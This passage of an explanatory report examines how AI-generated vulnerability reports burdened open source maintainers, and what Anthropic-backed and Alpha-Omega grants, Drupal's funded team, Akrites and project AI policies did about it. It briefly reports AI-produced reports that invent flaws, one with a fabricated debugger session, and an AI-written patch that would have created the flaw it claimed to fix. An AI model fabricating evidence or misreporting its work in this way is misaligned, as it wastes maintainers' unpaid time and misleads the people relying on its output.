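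The removals probably help most users, because code that nobody maintains can hide real flaws, though older kernels keep the deleted code and any flaws in it. The removals hurt the few people who still need that code. One person objected to Leemhuis that such users rarely follow kernel discussions and may not learn of a removal until the new version reaches them a year or more later. Another worried that Linux was coming to serve mainly large American technology companies. Kernel developer Krzysztof Kozlowski answered that nobody had offered time or money to maintain the drivers, and that users could still offer to help. Torvalds was willing to restore individual drivers that people use.

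### Whether attackers would have found the flaws anyway

Anthropic's main defence is that the flaws exist whether or not it looks for them. It expects many companies to have models as capable as Mythos soon, and wants defenders to go first. Zemlin similarly called this "the most dangerous period", in which attackers might gain a significant advantage. Stenberg partly agreed, writing that if curl had not asked Anthropic for a scan, other people would probably have found the same problems and reported them separately.

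There is some evidence for this. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched before Anthropic reported them, so other people do find the same flaws. He also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 CVEs he traced to Anthropic, and used this to question how dangerous the discoveries were. But the number would also be low if maintainers were fixing the flaws in time, so it doesn't show much either way.

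The defence is a good reason to search for flaws, but a weaker reason to report them faster than anyone can fix them. An attacker can still find and use a flaw while it waits in a maintainer's queue. Anthropic also follows the industry convention of publishing a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. The deadline usefully pushes large companies to act, but a volunteer may be unable to meet it.

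Too many reports can make software less safe. On 26 October curl began handling flaws of low and medium severity in public because its main maintainers were "strained, overloaded" and needed more help. Stenberg accepted that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit those flaws, but saw no way to avoid it. He blamed the "avalanche" of reports from all sources. Ten days after the change, curl received 45 more reports from Anthropic.

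The cost to maintainers is large compared with Anthropic's donations. At Robinson's two to eight hours per report and $100 an hour, checking all 5,087 reports would cost about $1 million to $4.1 million, not counting the fixes, which take longer. Anthropic's $4 million in cash would roughly cover the higher figure, but it went to three organisations that work across open source, while the reports went to 680 projects.

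## What the money paid for and whether the burden fell

In May 2026 Alpha-Omega began to fund Security Engineers in Residence, or SEIRs, who work under contract to open source organisations. There are now 26 across eleven groups of projects, including the Linux kernel, Node.js, Ruby and PHP, according to Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs*. They check incoming reports, explain the real ones to maintainers, help write fixes and search for flaws themselves. Larson had asked for this kind of help in December 2024.

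### Which grants can be traced

In May, the PHP Foundation, which supports the PHP programming language, announced an Ecosystem Security Team funded by Alpha-Omega (myvaultcms, *PHP Foundation 2025*, 2026). The Rust Foundation has an engineer in residence and, since September, a second Alpha-Omega-funded engineer who works on how Rust code reaches its users. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a non-profit that arranges security audits, has six researchers working through a backlog of about 450 reported issues.

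Alpha-Omega also announced the results of several audits in the autumn, including those of Hex, the package registry for the Erlang and Elixir languages, and Mbed TLS, an encryption library. The security firm X41 D-Sec worked with OSTIF to audit vLLM, a program for running large language models. An audit can make software safer, but it doesn't reduce false reports, and it gives maintainers new findings to deal with.

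| Recipient | Purpose | Source of the money | Known amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drupal | Part-time security team | Alpha-Omega | not known |
| PHP Foundation | Ecosystem Security Team | Alpha-Omega | not known |
| Rust Foundation | Two engineers | Alpha-Omega | not known |
| Hex, Mbed TLS, vLLM | Security audits | Alpha-Omega | not known |
| Akrites | Start-up money | Alpha-Omega | not known |
| Apache Software Foundation | Responsible AI initiative | mostly Anthropic, probably | $1.75 million |
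| Rust maintainers | Pay for routine maintenance | Google, AWS, OpenAI and Rust's leadership council | $350,000 |

The money in the last two rows is separate from the $12.5 million. Anthropic announced a $1.5 million gift to Apache the day before Apache launched its initiative, and that gift probably accounts for most of the Apache sum. The Rust money supports four maintainers in residence and two people with smaller grants, according to the Rust Foundation's *Congratulations to the First Round of Rust Project Maintainers in Residence*. The four divide their time between their teams' priorities and their own. The programme is small, but unlike most of the other grants, it pays maintainers directly for ordinary maintenance.

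None of Alpha-Omega's grants can be firmly tied to the March money. The SEIR programme is the most likely use, because it started within about ten weeks of the announcement and deals with the problem the donors described. But Alpha-Omega already had a yearly budget of over $7 million and was paying for engineers and audits before March, so it could have funded some of this work without the new money.

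At an assumed $100 an hour, 26 full-time engineers would cost roughly $2.7 million for six months. Alpha-Omega has renewed the programme for another six months, which would bring the total to $5.4 million, or 43% of the grant. The true cost is probably lower because some of the engineers work part time.

Alpha-Omega's *Grant Recipients* lists most of its awards from 2022 to 2025 with their amounts, such as $300,000 to Node.js in 2024 and $580,000 to the OpenJS Foundation in 2025. Nobody seems to have published a similar breakdown of the $12.5 million, though one may appear in Alpha-Omega's 2026 annual report. OpenSSF's share is even harder to trace because its visible output since March is mostly guidance and research.

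### A funded team at Drupal

Drupal gives the most detailed account of what a SEIR grant does. Its rules do not let engineers approve their own fixes, and Farriss explains in *Introducing the Drupal AI Security Initiative* that a single full-time engineer would have produced work faster than the volunteers could review it. The Drupal Association therefore divided a six-month grant among several part-time people: one writes fixes, two review them, one looks after the project's own servers and update system, and two coordinate. Both reviewers already belonged to the volunteer security team, so the grant partly pays for work they used to do for free.

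The team resolved ten security issues in its first six weeks. Its proposal had promised at least eight in six months, so the target was evidently low. The team had expected to spend most of its effort finding and fixing flaws, but adapting Drupal's procedures to the number of AI-assisted reports was harder. The reports were also better than expected. The team now wants software to check that each report contains enough detail to reproduce the flaw before a person reads it. This check would have caught the WebSocket report to curl, which had no working example, but perhaps not the HTTP/3 report, which included an invented debugger session.

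The number of published advisories then rose steeply. Farriss (2026) reports in *256 Advisories in Five Months* that Drupal averaged eight a month in early 2026. Drupal published 28 in June, 74 in September and 106 in October. The June to October total was 256, slightly more than in the previous 30 months combined.

These figures show that Drupal could handle far more confirmed flaws than before, but not that its maintainers had less work. Some of the increase came from the funded team itself, because it searches for flaws as well as answering reports. It searches partly with AI tools from Anthropic, one of the donors, and Farriss thanked Alpha-Omega for those tools.

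The extra work also put pressure on Drupal's release managers, who must test each fix and package it for every supported version before it can help users. *Drupal Core Maintainers Seek Security Release Changes Amid Funding Shortfall* (Jason, 2026) describes a set of security releases in November 2025 that needed 39 sets of code changes and came out later in the evening than planned. The release managers calculated that six advisories affecting seven supported versions could require as many as 86 sets.

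Money for release management was shrinking at the same time. In November 2026, Drupal shortened security support for its minor releases to eight months (Abbas, 2026, *Drupal Cuts Minor-Release Security Support to Eight Months Amid Funding Strain*). Website owners now have roughly two months to move to a new minor release before the old one stops getting security fixes. The change shifts some work from maintainers to users. Farriss had argued in July that both security and release management needed lasting funding, "not one-time support".

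### Rejecting reports faster

One measure aimed directly at slop was advice by Jacob Finkelman, the Rust Foundation's engineer in residence, which Alpha-Omega published on 8 October. He suggested that each project write down what its software is and is not for. One rough sentence is enough at first, and a formal analysis of possible attacks can come later.

The advice works because many faults are vulnerabilities only under certain conditions. Suppose a small library crashes when it reads a malformed settings file. If strangers can send it files over the internet, an attacker can use the crash to shut down a service, but if only the program's owner writes the files, the crash is an ordinary bug. The code alone doesn't show which is the case, so an AI scanner that has only the code may well report a vulnerability.

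The scanner may read a sentence such as "this library is for trusted files only" along with the code and drop the finding, so that no report goes out. If somebody sends a report anyway, the maintainer can point to the sentence and close the report without a long argument about hypothetical attackers.

The advice should help most with reports that describe a real fault but exaggerate its importance. In November, Anthropic's scanner reported 45 faults to curl as vulnerabilities, and 36 of them were ordinary bugs. The advice helps much less against invented flaws, because a maintainer still has to read the code to find out that a reported overflow doesn't exist.

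The method also depends on the sender or the scanner reading the documentation. Most early reports to curl covered issues that its bounty excluded in writing, though the written exclusions let the team reject them quickly. A project could also misuse the method by declaring awkward flaws out of scope, which would leave users exposed if they rely on the software for something it was not meant to do.

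OpenSSF's guide of November 2026 is for people who use AI to look for flaws themselves. It covers setting up an AI tool in an isolated environment, validating a finding, fixing it and preventing similar ones, according to Slashdot's *How Will AI Affect Open Source Development?* (2026). Its firmest rule is not to trust an AI-written patch without automated tests and human review. curl, for example, had just received a patch that would have created the flaw it claimed to fix. Maintainers would get fewer bad reports if people followed the guide, but those who send slop are unlikely to read it. An online course is due to follow.

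### Akrites

The donors' most ambitious joint effort after the grant was Akrites, which the Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 25 June. All five corporate groups behind the grant joined it, along with banks, security companies and others. Alpha-Omega promised start-up money, but the announcement gave no amount.

Before Akrites, several companies might find the same flaw and each send a report, sometimes with patches that conflicted. Members now share a security incident response team, which handles vulnerabilities and deals with the maintainers on everyone's behalf. It follows a single disclosure process:

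1. The team keeps the flaw confidential and works on a fix with the project's maintainers.
2. The fix goes into the project's own code, on the maintainers' terms.
3. Akrites helps operators of critical systems install the fix before attackers can use the flaw.

If an important package has no active maintainer, Akrites will act as "maintainer of last resort" and fix the latest version itself. This fills a gap, because Alpha-Omega's other programmes mostly help active maintainers. It might have helped with the old network drivers that kernel developers deleted in April because nobody would maintain them.

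Akrites also comes closer than the March grant to addressing the criticism, because it calls for the companies to change how they send reports. Matt Wilson of AWS said maintainers deserved "a coordinated partnership, not a flood of reports". Rebecca Rumbul, head of the Rust Foundation, said companies had taken maintainers' goodwill for granted for too long, and welcomed the promise of money and full-time help.

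However, the arrangement covers only its members, not the strangers with chatbots who sent the typical slop reports or the many independent researchers who now send valid AI-assisted reports. It also did not stop Anthropic from launching OSS Scanner, whose findings are unreviewed, in October.

The secrecy may also be unfair to smaller users, who will be exposed for longer if large banks and cloud companies install a fix before the public learns of the flaw. curl already gives Linux distributions up to a week's warning, but the distributions pass the fix on to millions of ordinary users. The foundation did not say in its announcement who would get early notice, or how early.

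It is hard to tell whether Akrites has reduced duplicate reports, since no results seem to be public. Maintainers clearly needed help when it launched in June. Varun Badhwar, head of the security company Endor Labs, said at the launch that they had patched fewer than 5% of the thousands of validated flaws from recent months, which is close to the 6% in Anthropic's figures for May.

### What maintainers said in October

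The estimate that a quarter of incoming pull requests are slop comes from a survey that the Linux Foundation's research arm published on 20 October. Red Hat, which sells open source software to businesses, sponsored the survey, with support from OpenSSF and two others.

Rudra (2026) points out in *Red Hat Funded a Report That Estimates 25% of PRs Are AI Slop* that only 111 of the 234 contributors and maintainers the foundation surveyed estimated the share of pull requests that were AI slop. The foundation recruited respondents through its own newsletters and social media and through partners such as Red Hat, so they are not a random sample of maintainers, and people who are angry about AI may have been more willing to answer. Nobody inspected the pull requests to check the estimates.

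What people counted is also a little unclear. The Linux Foundation defined slop as low-quality pull requests, but *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes the estimate as covering changes that are "low quality or AI-generated". A maintainer who counts every change written with AI will give a much higher figure than one who counts only the low-quality ones.

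Maintainers of large projects, those with more than 50 contributors, gave the gloomiest answers:

| | All maintainers | Large projects |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of pull requests that are slop | 25% | 31% |
| Maintainers who report more contributions | 59% | 69% |

In large projects, 64% of maintainers also said that reviews now took longer, and 63% worried about burnout, their most common concern. A big project's fame may outweigh the advantage of having more reviewers, as it probably did at curl. But this group is a fraction of an already small sample, so a difference of six percentage points in the slop estimates could easily be chance.

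Contributors described their own habits more favourably. Six in ten said they read AI-generated code line by line and test it fully before submitting it, though about one in five never mention that they used AI. Both sides may be telling the truth, since people who subscribe to a Linux Foundation newsletter are probably not the ones sending low-quality AI-generated submissions.

The estimate leaves out vulnerability reports, so it is a poor measure of the problem the grant was meant to solve. Pull requests and vulnerability reports can move in opposite directions, and slop reports to curl had nearly stopped by then. There is also no comparable estimate from before March, so nobody can tell whether the problem got better or worse even for pull requests.

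### Projects that tightened their rules

By October, fewer than half of the 119 people who answered a question about AI policy said their project had one. 35% said their project formally allows AI-assisted contributions, and 10%, about a dozen people, said it bans them. Another 23% said their project plans to write a policy, and the remaining 32% said it has no policy and no plans for one.

Rust adopted a policy on language models for its main code repository in August. Until then, the working rule was that anything was acceptable unless it was "obviously horrible", according to the Rust Project's *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (2026). The new rules, which are stricter and clearer, allow contributors to use the models with care, but not as a substitute for thinking or in ways that would weaken the project's shared understanding of its own code.

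The Rust Project makes decisions by consensus, and its members agreed on neither banning LLMs nor allowing their unrestricted use. Its *LLM Usage Policy* says that many of its clauses are unenforceable and tells reviewers that it is not their job to "play detective". That seems sensible after curl's experience, where hardly anyone admitted to using AI when asked. A written rule at least lets a reviewer reject a bad change without proving how its author made it.

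In November ESLint, a widely used tool for checking JavaScript code, ended a programme that paid contributors. In *ESLint Ends Paid Contributor Program as AI Upends Open Source Collaboration*, Gooding (2026) links the decision to the strain of AI-generated code and says that Rust, curl and the game engine Godot have also tightened their rules. The decision resembles the end of curl's bounty, since paying for contributions becomes harder to justify when they take little effort to make.

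These changes suggest that maintainers still felt under pressure eight months after the grant. They are weak evidence that the grant failed, though, because most of them concern code contributions. Rust had two Alpha-Omega engineers by the autumn, but they were hired to work on security and the supply of packages, not to review ordinary pull requests.

### What the figures can show about the grant

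The grant can't be the reason slop reports to curl stopped. Stenberg said in April that they had stopped, before the first engineers in residence started in May. Curl is not among the eleven groups Alpha-Omega lists, though OSTIF may help projects outside them. Better AI models are a much more likely cause.

The number of confirmed flaws rose after the grant. Across all software, the CVE catalogue gained 88,601 entries between January and 29 October 2026, 125.3% more than in the same period a year earlier, according to Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*. Drupal's count was still high in early December, when it issued 45 advisories for 36 add-on projects, according to The DropTimes' *Drupal Issues 45 Security Advisories Across 36 Contributed Projects* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges in *OSS Scanner* that many projects are "already overwhelmed" by reports, and recommends the service only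 to those that can keep up.

But a count of confirmed flaws is a poor measure of whether the money helped, because it rises whether funded engineers find new flaws by scanning code or publish more advisories by clearing a backlog. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, another recipient, scans its own packages, and its CVE numbers went from one in January to 80 in August. That could mean its software is becoming safer, its maintainers are busier, or both.

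Alpha-Omega's own figures measure activity. It projects that the engineers will validate, triage or fix about 7,300 findings in six months and answer about 380 requests from maintainers for help. It calculated these numbers from surveys that each covered two weeks, and says they are not audited totals.

The larger figure is about eleven findings a week for each engineer. By Robinson's estimate of two to eight hours per report, those would take 22 to 86 hours a week, so the projection is believable only if most findings can be handled quickly. Even half the projected number would be substantial work, since Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers by November. Alpha-Omega does not say how many of the 7,300 findings its engineers made themselves and how many came from outsiders, though only the outsiders' findings would have reached maintainers anyway.

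Measuring the grant's effect would require comparing projects that received help with similar ones that did not. No such comparison exists, and a simple one would mislead. Alpha-Omega chooses important projects, which attract more attention from researchers and attackers, so its recipients might get more reports even if the help works well. The number and quality of reports were also changing everywhere during the same months.

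Alpha-Omega could fairly easily compare the applicants it funds with those it turns down. It could ask both groups how many reports they receive, how many are false, how long the average report waits for a decision, and how many unpaid hours it takes, then compare the groups after six months. Waiting time and unpaid hours would measure the burden better than the number of CVEs, because they can fall even while the number of flaws rises.

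Drupal gives the best evidence so far that the money helped. The grant paid volunteers for reviewing, and within six weeks the team had resolved slightly more issues than the minimum it had promised for six months. But this is one project's account of its own grant, and its release managers are still short of money. The SEIR programme's second six months should run until about May 2027, and Alpha-Omega has not announced how the engineers will be paid after that.
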